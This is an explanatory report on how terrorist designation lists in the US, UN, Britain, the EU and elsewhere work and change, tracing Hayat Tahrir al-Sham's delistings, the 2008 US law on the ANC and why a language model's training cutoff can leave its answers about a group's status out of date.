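# Changing terrorist designations and what AI models know about armed groups

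## Terrorist lists, their legal effects and the training date of a model

A terrorist designation, called proscription in Britain, is an official act that places a group or person on a terrorist list. Governments and the United Nations keep separate lists and sometimes remove names from them, which is called delisting. People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions like "Is HTS a terrorist organization?" Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is the Islamist armed group that led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. Most of a model's information about any such group comes from training text that ends at some past date.

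Whether HTS is a designated terrorist group depends on the list and the date. The US took HTS off one of its two main terrorist lists on 8 July 2025 and off the other on 24 August 2026, according to *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), an advisory from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. Britain announced its removal in October 2025, and a UN committee followed in February 2026. So on 1 January 2026 HTS was off the British list and one US list, but still on the other US list and the UN's. After the last US removal, the Russian state news agency TASS still described HTS as "outlawed in Russia" in its report *US revokes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism*.

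### The two US lists

The Secretary of State decides which groups go on the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs), under a section that Congress added to the Immigration and Nationality Act in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) sets out the legal test. The group must be foreign. It must engage in "terrorist activity" or "terrorism", or retain the capability and intent to do so. It must also threaten the security of US nationals or the country's defense, foreign relations or economic interests. US law defines "terrorist activity" as particular violent acts, such as hijackings and assassinations, largely regardless of motive, and "terrorism" as "premeditated, politically motivated violence perpetrated against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or clandestine agents".

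The Secretary of State works with the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General and compiles an administrative record, part of which may be classified. A listed group can then petition the federal appeals court in Washington. PolicyRisk's *Title 8, §1189*, a plain-language guide to the statute, explains that the judges review only that record and that the government may show them the classified part in private. They can set a designation aside if it is arbitrary or if the Secretary skipped a required step, but they do not hold a trial on whether the group is a terrorist organization. Judge Randolph called the statute "unique, procedurally and substantively" when he ruled on challenges by an Iranian opposition group and the Tamil Tigers to their 1997 designations.

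Even within this one list, the date on a decision can differ from the date it takes effect, which is when the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, publishes it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's memo revoking the FTO designation of HTS was dated 23 June 2025, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, but HTS remained an FTO until the Register published the revocation on 8 July.

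Listing a group as a Foreign Terrorist Organization has three main effects. Giving the group "material support" becomes a federal crime. Its foreign members and representatives become inadmissible to the US, and the government can in some circumstances deport those already there. The Treasury may also order US banks to block transactions involving the group's assets. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 groups on the list in September 2025. US immigration law also treats any group of two or more people that engages in terrorist activity as a terrorist organization, so a person can be inadmissible because of ties to a group that no official has designated.

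The other US list comes from Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush signed twelve days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those on it are called Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs). Either the Secretary of State or the Treasury Secretary can add a name, and the criteria are broader than those for FTOs. They cover foreign groups and persons who have committed, or pose a significant risk of committing, terrorist acts that threaten the US, as well as those who finance, assist or act for someone already listed. The list can include individuals as well as companies and charities, while the FTO list is limited to organizations. According to a briefing by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), supporters of an FTO can be added to the SDGT list.

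An SDGT listing freezes any property the group or person has under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them without a license from OFAC. It does not trigger the material support offense attached to the FTO list, but willfully violating the sanctions is also a serious crime. Officials often use both powers at once. All 14 groups that Rubio had named as FTOs by September 2025 were also SDGTs. The two designations are legally distinct, and a 2001 statute on GovInfo lists them separately.

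HTS was on the SDGT list alone for more than a year, so its case shows fairly well what that listing does by itself. Because the group had a part in Syria's new government, the sanctions on HTS would also have blocked dealings with that government, and the Treasury had to issue a general permission, General License 25, to allow them. *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (Güngör, 2026) reports that the Treasury withdrew the license as "no longer necessary" when HTS left the list. According to Shafaq News' *Washington removes Syria from terrorism list, eases HTS restrictions*, Americans can now deal with HTS without OFAC's permission, provided the deal involves no other sanctioned person or prohibited activity.

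### The United Nations list

The UN 1267 list is named after a 1999 Security Council resolution. A committee of all 15 Council members decides whom to list based on association with ISIL (Da'esh) or Al-Qaida, which means financing, arming, recruiting for or otherwise supporting the activities of either group. A group with no tie to either does not belong on the list, however violent it is.

The committee acts when no member objects. On the removal of HTS, the Greek broadcaster Skai's *ΟΗΕ* quotes the formal finding: no member had recorded an objection, and none had asked to send the matter up to the full Council. (Some press accounts called this a Council vote.)

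A UN listing brings an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*. The Council imposes these measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so they bind every member state. Governments have to freeze bank accounts and prosecute people under their own laws, because the UN does neither.

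National lists are therefore not wholly independent of the UN's. In Just Security's *Understanding the Trump Administration’s Delisting of Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham*, a former head of the State Department's designations office argued in July 2025 that the US could not take HTS off the SDGT list while the UN listing stood without breaching its UN obligations. Revoking the FTO designation did not raise this problem. The UN removed HTS from its list six months before the US took it off the SDGT list, which fits his argument, but the timing alone does not prove that the UN listing delayed the US decision.

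### British and European listing

In Britain the Home Secretary proscribes organizations under the Terrorism Act 2000. The Home Office's guidance, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025), describes two steps. The Home Secretary must first believe that the organization is "concerned in terrorism", meaning that it commits, prepares for, promotes or encourages terrorism, or is otherwise involved in it. Terrorism includes violence, serious damage to property and serious disruption of electronic systems, if the purpose is to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The Home Secretary then decides whether a ban is proportionate, considering factors such as the scale of the group's activities, the threat to Britain and to British nationals abroad, and the need to support other countries against terrorism.

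Parliament has to approve the order. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), a judgment about the ban on the protest group Palestine Action, records that the Home Secretary announced the decision on 23 June 2025 and that the order took effect on 5 July, after votes in both Houses. Courts can review the decision afterwards. In that case, the Divisional Court accepted two of the many grounds of challenge before the dispute went to a higher court.

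The Home Secretary can also order that a new name be treated as an alias of a group already on the list. Britain banned HTS this way in 2017, as an alias of al-Qaeda, according to the ministerial statement in Hansard's *Deproscription of Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham* (2025). A search of the list's main headings for "Hayat Tahrir al-Sham" would have found no entry, although the ban fully covered the group.

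British proscription restricts speech more than the US lists do. It is a crime to belong to a proscribed group, to invite support for it, including moral support, or to express an opinion favorable to it while reckless as to whether the listener will be encouraged to support it. These offenses carry up to 14 years in prison. Displaying the group's flag or clothing in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. None of these offenses applies to a group that appears only on an asset-freeze list, so the legal consequences for someone who speaks at a rally depend heavily on whether the UK has proscribed the group or only sanctioned it.

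The European Union has no direct counterpart to these speech offenses. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, keeps a terrorist list under a 2001 instrument known as Common Position 931. It adds a name by unanimous decision, and only after a court or other competent authority has taken a decision against the group based on serious and credible evidence. It must review each name at least every six months. Listing freezes the group's funds and forbids anyone in the EU to make money available to it, while national law governs prosecution for terrorist offenses. The UN 1267 list enters EU law through a separate regulation, so a group can be under an EU asset freeze without appearing on the list journalists usually call "the EU terrorist list".

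### Material support and the cost of a wrong answer

Material support means money, goods, services or other help to a listed group. The US definition includes training, transport, lodging, personnel and "expert advice or assistance", and exempts only medicine and religious materials. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew of the designation or knew that the group engaged in terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to further its violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld the law even as applied to people who wanted to train listed groups to resolve disputes peacefully, though it held that the law does not cover independent advocacy.

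With a definition this broad, wrongly describing a group as listed or as unlisted can cause harm. Suppose an aid worker asks a chatbot whether her charity may pay a local armed group's office so that the charity can truck flour through the group's territory. If the chatbot wrongly answers that the group is not on any list, she may go ahead with a payment that exposes the charity to prosecution. Her ignorance might defeat a criminal charge, but OFAC can impose civil penalties for a sanctions breach without proving that she knew the group was listed. If the chatbot wrongly answers that the group is still listed, the charity may cancel a lawful delivery and leave people without flour, and nobody else will notice the error.

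An answer can also be right about one list but badly misleading overall. In August 2025, it was true that the US no longer designated HTS as a Foreign Terrorist Organization. But an American company that read this as permission to do business with HTS would still have needed a license, because HTS was still designated as an SDGT. According to Just Security, nearly all the news reports and think-tank pieces on the July 2025 decision had missed this.

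### Being listed and being illegitimate

Listing a group as terrorist, or removing it from a list, can affect how others see the group, but it doesn't determine whether the group is legitimate, meaning whether its cause, conduct or claim to rule is justified. Theories differ on how to judge legitimacy, and officials don't have to judge it to list a group. The US Secretary of State must find a threat to Americans or to US interests, so the FTO list can include a group with a just cause and must leave out a murderous group that threatens neither. The UK Home Secretary may give weight to the wishes of allied governments. In *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list* (Massoud, 2026), Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, a research organization on armed conflict, said that taking HTS off the UN list "wasn’t necessary for recognition" of the new Syrian government,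 which most states already dealt with. She thought the removal did bolster the legitimacy of the Syrian president's break with jihadism.

### Training cutoff, stored knowledge and retrieval

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. After many thousands of sentences in which "Hayat Tahrir al-Sham" appears near "designated terrorist organization", the parameters make the second phrase a likely continuation of the first. Developers then train the model further, using sample answers and ratings to shape how it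 replies to people. Once they release it, its parameters stay fixed until they train it again.

The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Coverage is already thin in the last months before it, because people go on writing about an event for years. The Congressional Research Service's brief on the FTO list, dated 11 September 2025, states that HTS "remains an SDGT". That was correct until 24 August 2026. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 could have trained on this careful brief from a reliable body, but not on the OFAC advisory that made it out of date.

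Stored knowledge is the information a model can produce from its parameters alone. In retrieval, software around the model fetches documents, usually through a web search, and adds their text to the model's input before it generates an answer. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, so a new conversation without a search relies on the same stored knowledge as before.

With retrieval, a model's answer can be only as current as the page it draws on. The February 2025 edition of the Home Office guidance lists HTS as another name for Al Qa'ida. The update log on the guidance's main web page, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2013), which the Home Office still maintains, records that HTS is no longer listed that way. A search tool could return either the February 2025 edition or the main page.

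## How a designation is lifted, and what the 2008 law did for the ANC

A group usually stays on a terrorist list until someone with the power to remove it does so. Under US law, the Secretary of State, a court or Congress can remove a group. For the UN list, a committee of the Security Council has that power. In 2008 Congress changed how US immigration law treated the African National Congress (ANC), which fought apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, and has led every South African government since 1994. People often describe this change as the US taking the ANC off its terrorist list, but the ANC was never on the US list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs).

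### Routes off the US list

The Secretary of State can revoke an FTO designation at any time. The statute, in Title 8 of the U.S. Code (*Aliens and Nationality*), allows this if the circumstances behind the designation have changed enough to warrant revocation, or if U.S. national security warrants it. The second condition does not require any change in the group. Because "national security" includes foreign relations, a Secretary who thinks a listing is damaging U.S. policy in a region can lawfully end it, even if the group is still fighting.

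Removal follows much the same steps as listing, including seven days' notice to congressional leaders, and takes effect on publication unless the published notice gives another date. Prosecutors can still bring cases over conduct before the revocation, so someone who sent money to a group while it was listed can go to prison for it after the group is removed.

A listed group can also petition for removal two years after its designation, and again two years after each refusal. It must provide evidence that its circumstances have changed enough to justify removal. The Secretary has 180 days to decide, and the group has 30 days after a refusal to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The designation stays in force while the case is pending. Only the group can use this route, and a person on trial for material support is not allowed to argue that the Secretary should never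 have listed the group.

Congress can revoke a designation by passing an Act. None of the FTO removals so far appears to have happened this way.

If no petition prompts a review for five years, the Secretary must review the designation anyway, and no court can review the result. This requirement matters most for groups that no longer exist, because they have nobody left to file a petition.

Congress introduced the five-year review in December 2004. Until then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, a designation expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Since the change, a group stays on the list if the State Department does nothing. The first five groups to leave the list did so on 8 October 1999 and 8 October 2001, exactly two and four years after the first listings took effect.

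The reviews remove some groups. In May 2022 the State Department dropped five at once but kept al-Qaeda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. removes five groups from terrorist blacklist but keeps Al Qaeda* (2022). The department said that the five no longer engaged in terrorism and no longer had the capability and intent to do so. But a review can also keep a fading group on the list. In December 2024, the U.S. State Department (2024) kept Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian jihadist network, along with Boko Haram, Hizballah and others, finding that their circumstances had not changed enough. Jemaah Islamiyah's leaders had announced its dissolution about six months earlier. Officials can reasonably wait to see whether such an announcement holds. That explanation is less convincing for the Tamil Tigers, who were still an FTO in September 2025 although the Sri Lankan army had defeated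 them in 2009. A group's listing is therefore weak evidence that it is still active.

No law sets a comparable timetable for reviewing old entries on the SDGT list. The State Department or the Treasury can remove a name whenever it chooses, and a listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider.

### The Mujahedin-e Khalq, the FARC and the Houthis

The Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group, lost its first court challenge in 1999, in the case that produced Randolph's opinion. In 2008 it petitioned under the new procedure, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice denied the petition. The appeals court sent the matter back to the State Department in July 2010 because the department had not let the MEK see and answer the unclassified evidence before deciding. Almost two years passed without a new decision. On 1 June 2012 the court gave Secretary Hillary Clinton four months to make one and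 warned that it would otherwise set the designation aside itself.

Clinton revoked the designation on 28 September 2012, a few days before the deadline. Her department cited the group's renunciation of violence, the lack of confirmed attacks for more than a decade and its cooperation in closing its camp in Iraq. The MEK's supporters, including well-known former US officials, had also lobbied hard for the removal. This was only partly a removal by court order, because the judges forced the Secretary to decide but never ruled that the MEK was not a terrorist organization. The group has not returned to the list.

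The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army, signed a peace agreement with the Colombian government in 2016 and then disarmed. The US kept it on the FTO list for another five years. According to Congressional Research Service tables, the US removed the FARC on 1 December 2021 and on the same day added two successor groups, Segunda Marquetalia and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia – People's Army (FARC-EP). Their leaders were commanders who had rejected the agreement or had gone back to war after signing it.

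Both were still FTOs in September 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence, still shows FARC-EP in its chart for law enforcement, *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026). "FARC-EP" was also the full name of the original FARC, so someone who asks whether the FARC is a designated terrorist organization could mean the army that disarmed, which is no longer listed, or the dissidents who took over its name, who are listed.

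The Houthis, formally Ansar Allah, are an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, including the capital. They became an FTO on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term. Joe Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, revoked the designation 28 days later, on 16 February, because he worried it would deter companies from shipping food and fuel to a country close to famine. The new administration viewed the harm from the listing differently from its predecessor. The Houthis had not laid down their weapons or signed anything in those four weeks.

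After Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea, the Biden administration put the Houthis back on the SDGT list in early 2024 but left them off the FTO list. After returning to office, Trump ordered officials to restore the FTO designation, which took effect on 5 March 2025. The group was on both lists in September 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence mentions only one FTO removal between June 2025 and July 2026, that of HTS. News articles from December 2020, February 2021, March 2021, mid-2024 and today could therefore all describe the Houthis' US status correctly and still conflict.

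### Removal from the UN list

A member state can ask the committee that runs the UN 1267 list to remove a name. The committee acts only when no member objects, so a single member can keep a name on the list even if the other 14 want to remove it.

Since 2009 a listed person or group has been able to apply for removal without a government's help. The Security Council set up an Ombudsperson, an independent official who collects information from governments, questions the applicant and writes a report with a recommendation. The Council strengthened the office in 2011. Until then, one committee member's objection was enough to keep a name on the list. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all the members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

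### How often the US has removed a group

In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed 81 current FTOs and 21 removals, using names from the State Department's list. About one in five of these 102 designations, which date back to October 1997, has ended. They cover 101 groups because the Houthis are listed as both current and removed.

Older designations are much more likely to have ended. Of the 28 designations in the tables that date from October 1997, 15 have ended, compared with only six of the 74 made since then.

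The State Department's notices mostly repeat the wording of the statute, so they often do not explain what actually changed. Sorting the 21 removals by reason means looking at what had happened to each group:

| Main reason | Groups and year of removal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The group had dissolved, collapsed or stopped its attacks | Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, Khmer Rouge, Manuel Rodriguez Patriotic Front Dissidents (1999); Japanese Red Army, Tupac Amaru Revolution Movement (2001); Revolutionary Nuclei (2009); Armed Islamic Group (2010); Moroccan Islamic Combatant Group (2013); Revolutionary Organization 17 November, Libyan Islamic Fighting Group (2015); Abu Nidal Organization (2017); Aum Shinrikyo, Basque Fatherland and Liberty, Gama'a al-Islamiyya, Kahane Chai, Mujahidin Shura Council (2022) | 16 |
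| The group had disarmed under an agreement with its government | United Self Defense Forces of Colombia (2014), FARC (2021) | 2 |
| Politics or policy had changed and the group was still a going concern | MEK (2012), Houthis (2021), HTS (2025) | 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The MEK had given up violence, so it could move to the first row, though it was still a functioning organization with a legal team and a court deadline in its favor. The Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine stopped meeting the criteria in 1999 but still exists. Even so, the US mostly removes groups that no longer matter, and it has rarely removed one with any prospect of governing.

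The United States is now adding groups much faster than it removes them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted eighteen new FTOs between June 2025 and July 2026. Three were already among the 81, so the list had at least 96 names by then. Many of the new entries are criminal organizations. Rubio signed the designation of two Mexican groups, the Juárez Cartel and Los Viagras, on 2 July 2026, and the Federal Register published it about two weeks later, according to the copy of the notice in Small Wars Journal (2026).

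### The ANC was never a Foreign Terrorist Organization

The dates make it very unlikely that the ANC was ever on the FTO list. Congress created the list in 1996, and the first designations took effect in October 1997. By then, the ANC leader Nelson Mandela had been South Africa's president for more than three years.

The lists confirm this. The ANC is in neither the Congressional Research Service's table of current FTOs nor its table of former ones. It is also absent from the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (2008), a fact sheet dated 8 April 2008, less than three months before the law on the ANC. An SDGT listing, possible only from 2001, would have barred Americans from dealing with South Africa's ruling party, and no such ban was in force.

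The US did have an older set of official descriptions and an immigration law with a very wide reach. The fact-checking site Snopes reports that the State Department in 1988 named the ANC among "organizations that engage in terrorism", while also noting that the ANC disavowed a strategy of deliberately targeting civilians. That description appeared in a government publication. It had none of the legal procedures or effects of the later FTO list, and nobody could revoke it through a notice in the Federal Register.

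The immigration law was the obstacle because its definition of a terrorist organization also covers groups that no official has designated. Congress added that part of the definition in October 2001, seven years after the ANC came to power. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 2001 amendments also applied, with some exceptions, to earlier conduct. The ANC had fought an armed campaign against the apartheid government, so the law could apply to its members without any official decision about the ANC.

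### What the 2008 law changed

Congress dealt with this in *Public Law 110–257*, which President George W. Bush signed on 1 July 2008. The law is barely more than a page long. Its title accurately describes it as removing the ANC from "treatment as a terrorist organization for certain acts or events", since it changes how the ANC is treated, and only for certain acts.

In December 2007, Congress exempted several armed groups from the immigration definition of a terrorist organization through a provision in its annual spending law. Section 1 of the 2008 law adds "the African National Congress (ANC)" to that list, after the Karenni National Progressive Party, which is from Burma. According to the Library of Congress summary carried by ProPublica, events before the spending law took effect on 26 December 2007 no longer make the ANC a terrorist organization for the purpose of keeping people out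 of the US on terrorism grounds. Later acts could still count against it. No official has to approve the exemption.

Section 1 deals only with the group, but a person can also be inadmissible for what he or she did personally. Section 2 allows the Secretary of State or the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting each other and the Attorney General, to decide that certain bars do not apply to someone's activities with the ANC against apartheid. These bars cover terrorist activity, multiple criminal convictions, and crimes of "moral turpitude" (a legal term for seriously dishonest or violent offenses). The criminal bars mattered because South Africa's courts had convicted many ANC members under apartheid.

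The Secretary has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over this exemption, so an applicant who does not get it cannot go to court. Congress added a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement that the two Secretaries should use the power immediately, where appropriate, for current and former South African officials.

The Senate narrowed the exemption before the final vote. Its amendment excluded people with drug convictions and people likely to engage in terrorist activity, according to the index entry in the Congressional Record's *South Africa, Republic of*. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2979* (2008), was broader. John Kerry introduced it with ten other senators, and it would have let officials waive the bars for anyone who had taken part in activities against apartheid rule. The final law requires an association with the ANC, so a former member of the rival Pan Africanist Congress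 could have qualified under Kerry's bill but does not benefit from section 2.

Section 3 requires the Secretary of State to take "all necessary steps" to update the databases that officials use to decide who may enter the United States, working with the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the head of the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. This is the only part of the law that places a duty on officials. When Howard Berman, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill, he announced a broader goal of removing any notation in any US database that characterized the ANC and its leaders as terrorists. The final text requires only that the databases be consistent with the exemptions in section 2, which apply only if officials grant them. Section 3 sets no deadline and does not require anyone to report back to Congress.

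That weakness seems to have led border officers in New York to detain Tokyo Sexwale, a former ANC prisoner and government minister, in October 2013. Press reports at the time attributed the detention to his name still being on a watch list.

### Was Mandela on the terror watch list until 2008?

The claim is very common, and Snopes rates it "True". Whether that is right depends on what "watch list" means.

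If "watch list" means a database that visa and border officials check, there is good evidence that Mandela was on one. Rice told a Senate committee in April 2008 that she still had to issue waivers for South Africa's foreign minister and for Mandela, and called the matter "rather embarrassing", according to Agence France-Presse's *Mandela finally dropped from US terror watch list* (2008). Barbara Lee, the California congresswoman who brought the bill to the House floor for the final vote, said in the debate that Mandela was on the "terrorist watch list" and needed a waiver to visit (Congressional Record, 2008). Section 3 of the law would also make little sense if no database contained such entries.

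If the claim means that Mandela or the ANC was on the public list of terrorist organizations, it is false. Readers could easily take it this way, because people usually mean the FTO list when they say "the US terror list". Snopes never mentions the distinction.

Some of the details are uncertain. The law does not name Mandela, and the database entry is not public, so the entry's exact wording and date are unknown. Agence France-Presse describes the watch list as three decades old, which would date it to about 1978, but in the same report a State Department spokesman dates the law behind it to the 1980s. Snopes puts the decision in the Reagan years and says ties to communist parties were one of the main reasons. Berman said that the US treatment of the ANC rested "solely" on its designation by the apartheid government. That can't be a complete legal explanation, since the bar came from US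 immigration law, but it may be a fair account of how the ANC's name got into the files.

The July 2008 law gave officials the power to exempt Mandela and told them to update their records, but it did not itself delete his entry, so the phrase "until 2008" also needs care. A spokesman said there would be no "extra hoops" for him or other ANC members, but the law left that largely to the officials applying it.

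US immigration law treated the ANC as a terrorist organization until July 2008, so Mandela needed a waiver to enter the country. He was still able to address Congress in 1990 and visit many times afterwards. Neither he nor the ANC was ever on the FTO list.

### Fourteen years without a review

South Africa held its first democratic election in April 1994. The US took another 14 years to change its treatment of the party that won it. Hostility to the ANC does not explain the delay very well, at least by the end. Both chambers passed the final text by unanimous consent on the same day, and Ed Royce, a Republican, told the House that it corrected "a longstanding error". (Unanimity in 2008 does not prove that the same bill would have passed in 1995.)

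A better explanation is that no official had the job of revisiting the question. If the ANC had been an FTO in 1997, its designation would have expired in October 1999 unless the Secretary of State signed a new finding that the governing party of a friendly country still met the terrorism criteria. It is hard to imagine any Secretary doing so. The ANC could also have challenged the designation in court. Because it was not on the list, neither expiry nor a court challenge was possible, which probably made its problem last longer.

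The waivers also reduced the pressure to fix the rule, because the State Department could issue one each time a minister or Mandela himself wanted to visit. The burden fell on South African visitors, who could not vote for members of Congress. Less famous ANC veterans, without a Secretary of State to intervene for them, presumably found it harder to visit.

Most members of Congress do not seem to have known about the ANC's status. Lee told the House that South Africans had raised the matter with her on a visit in December 2007, and that many of her colleagues "either had forgotten or really did not know that". That same month, Congress passed the spending law that exempted other armed groups by name but left out the ANC, the best-known case. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration* notes that the law also gave immigration authorities wider powers to waive the terrorism bars. Once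 Lee and others took up the omission, Congress corrected it in about seven months.

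## Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: one group, several lists, different dates

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) began as al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, and its former leader now runs the country. The United States, Britain, Canada and the United Nations removed it from their terrorist lists one at a time and gave different reasons.

### From al-Nusra Front to the government of Syria

The group began as al-Nusra Front early in Syria's civil war. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq and later the Islamic State (ISIS), had sent a subordinate known as Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani to set up operations in Syria. By December 2012, al-Nusra had claimed nearly 600 attacks in just over a year, including 40 suicide attacks, according to a State Department announcement quoted by Just Security. Al-Jawlani now uses his original name, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and is Syria's president.

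Al-Baghdadi and al-Jawlani split in 2013. Al-Jawlani swore allegiance directly to the head of al-Qaeda, and his group and ISIS became violent rivals. In July 2016 he announced that al-Nusra was now called Jabhat Fath al-Sham and had no ties to any outside organization. In January 2017 the group merged with other factions to form HTS. News reports sometimes treat the renaming and the merger as one event. Fakti.bg's *UN Security Council lifts sanctions against Syrian Presidents group*, for example, dates the name HTS to 2016.

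US officials did not believe that the break with al-Qaeda was real. In May 2018 the State Department added HTS to its listing as another name for al-Nusra, and Nathan Sales, the department's counterterrorism coordinator, said that the US was "not fooled" by the rebranding. The UN's entry, which the UN Security Council (2026) reproduced in a notice to member states, likewise described HTS as a "vehicle" that al-Nusra had created to pursue its goals as al-Qaeda's affiliate. By July 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Just Security, the UN's own monitoring team had concluded that HTS had no "active ties" to al-Qaeda, but the wording stayed in place until the UN deleted the entry in February 2026. In January 2026 the UN list was therefore still correct about HTS's legal status, but its description of the group was outdated.

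HTS led the rebel offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Al-Sharaa then announced the dissolution of all the armed groups that had taken part, including his own, and became interim president in late January 2025. The announcement had no automatic legal effect on any list, and the last US listing of HTS remained in force for about a year and a half afterward.

### When each list changed

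The table gives the dates for HTS, and then for its leaders and for Syria as a state.

| List | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) | 11 December 2012, as another name for al-Qaeda in Iraq | 8 July 2025 |
| US Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs) | 11 December 2012, in the same way | 24 August 2026 |
| UN 1267 list | 30 May 2013, as another name for al-Qaeda in Iraq; own entry from 14 May 2014 | 27 February 2026 |
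| British proscription | 2013 as al-Nusrah Front and 2017 as HTS, both as other names for al-Qaeda | October 2025, for the name HTS |
| British asset freeze | Followed the UN entry | By 4 March 2026 |
| Canadian Criminal Code list | 7 November 2013, as Jabhat al-Nusra | 4 December 2025 |
| EU asset freeze | Followed the UN entry | Date unclear |
| Turkish list | 2018, for the name HTS | Unclear |
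| Russian list | 2020, for the name HTS | Still banned in August 2026 |
| **Related listings** | | |
| Al-Sharaa and Interior Minister Anas Khattab, UN 1267 list | 2013 and 2014 | 6 November 2025 |
| Al-Sharaa, US SDGT list | 16 May 2013 | Decision dated 7 November 2025, published 1 December |
| Syria, US State Sponsors of Terrorism | 1979 | 24 August 2026 |

In the United States, Britain and Canada, the widely reported delisting of HTS left an asset freeze in place. On the day the US revoked the FTO designation, a State Department spokesperson told Rudaw that HTS "remains identified as an alias of Al-Nusrah Front", which was still an SDGT.

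Britain ended its ban on the group through the Home Office's *Proscribed Organisations (Name Change) (Revocation) Order 2025* (2025), which ministers made on 17 October and laid before Parliament three days later. Such an order becomes law without a vote unless Parliament rejects it. But Britain's separate sanctions list still carried the UN's entry for the group. The group was removed from that list on 4 March 2026, five days after the UN acted, according to *Financial Sanction Notice 15 of 2026* (2026) from the TCI Financial Services Commission, the regulator in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory.

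Britain may still ban the group under its old name, "al-Nusrah Front", despite removing HTS from its list. A footnote to *The Proscribed Organisations (Name Change) Order 2017* (2017), which banned HTS, shows that a separate order from 2013 made the old name another name for al-Qaeda. The minister's statement in Hansard on the removal mentions only HTS, so the old name remains banned if the 2013 order still stands. The US, the UN and Canada removed both names together.

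Canada's cabinet removed HTS from its list of terrorist entities on 4 December 2025. Prosecutors would then have to prove that terrorism was among the group's purposes or activities, which they need not do for a listed group. HTS was still under Canadian sanctions because it was on the UN list, as Global Sanctions' *Canada removes Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist entities list* (2025) pointed out four days later. The government's announcement, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada announces measures related to Syria* (2025), also warned that prohibitions under UN resolutions might still apply.

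The EU's position is harder to date. Its freeze on HTS followed the UN entry, so it should have ended soon after the UN removal. In February 2026 Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that the UN designations had "lived on for months past US and EU removal". This was imprecise, because the US still listed HTS as an SDGT at the time. She may have been thinking of the EU's economic sanctions on Syria, most of which it lifted in 2025. It is also unclear whether Turkey has formally removed HTS from its list.

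Russia had no way to take a group off its terrorist list until December 2024, when its parliament passed a law allowing removal if a group has "ceased activities aimed at promoting and supporting terrorism", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Supreme Court removes Taliban from list of terror organisations* (2025). In April 2025 the Supreme Court used the law to lift the ban on the Taliban "temporarily", at the request of the Prosecutor General. The German broadcaster DW suggested that Moscow might use the same procedure for HTS. Moscow does not appear to have done so, since TASS was still calling the group outlawed in late August 2026.

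### How the UN removals got past China

Russia voted to remove al-Sharaa from the UN list in November 2025 and raised no objection to removing HTS three months later. In July 2025, the former State Department official writing in Just Security had wrongly expected Russia to be the main obstacle at the UN. Assad had fled to Moscow, and the official thought Russia would want substantial concessions before it agreed to end the listings.

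China was the Security Council member reluctant to lift the sanctions. It had expressed "serious reservations" as early as February 2025, according to *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions* (Abdulghany, 2026). Its main concern was the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group whose fighters had joined the new Syrian army. In June 2025, the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have removed al-Sharaa, Khattab and HTS from the sanctions list together. After months of negotiation, the Council removed the two men first and left the group for later.

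Resolution 2799 of 6 November 2025 removed al-Sharaa and Khattab from the UN sanctions list. Fourteen members of the Security Council voted for it and China abstained (Karsu, 2025, *UN Security Council Removes Syrian Officials from the Sanctions List*). China had asked for a time limit on the removal and a later review by the Council, but got neither. The resolution did not cover HTS, which al-Sharaa had led and which stayed on the UN list for almost four more months.

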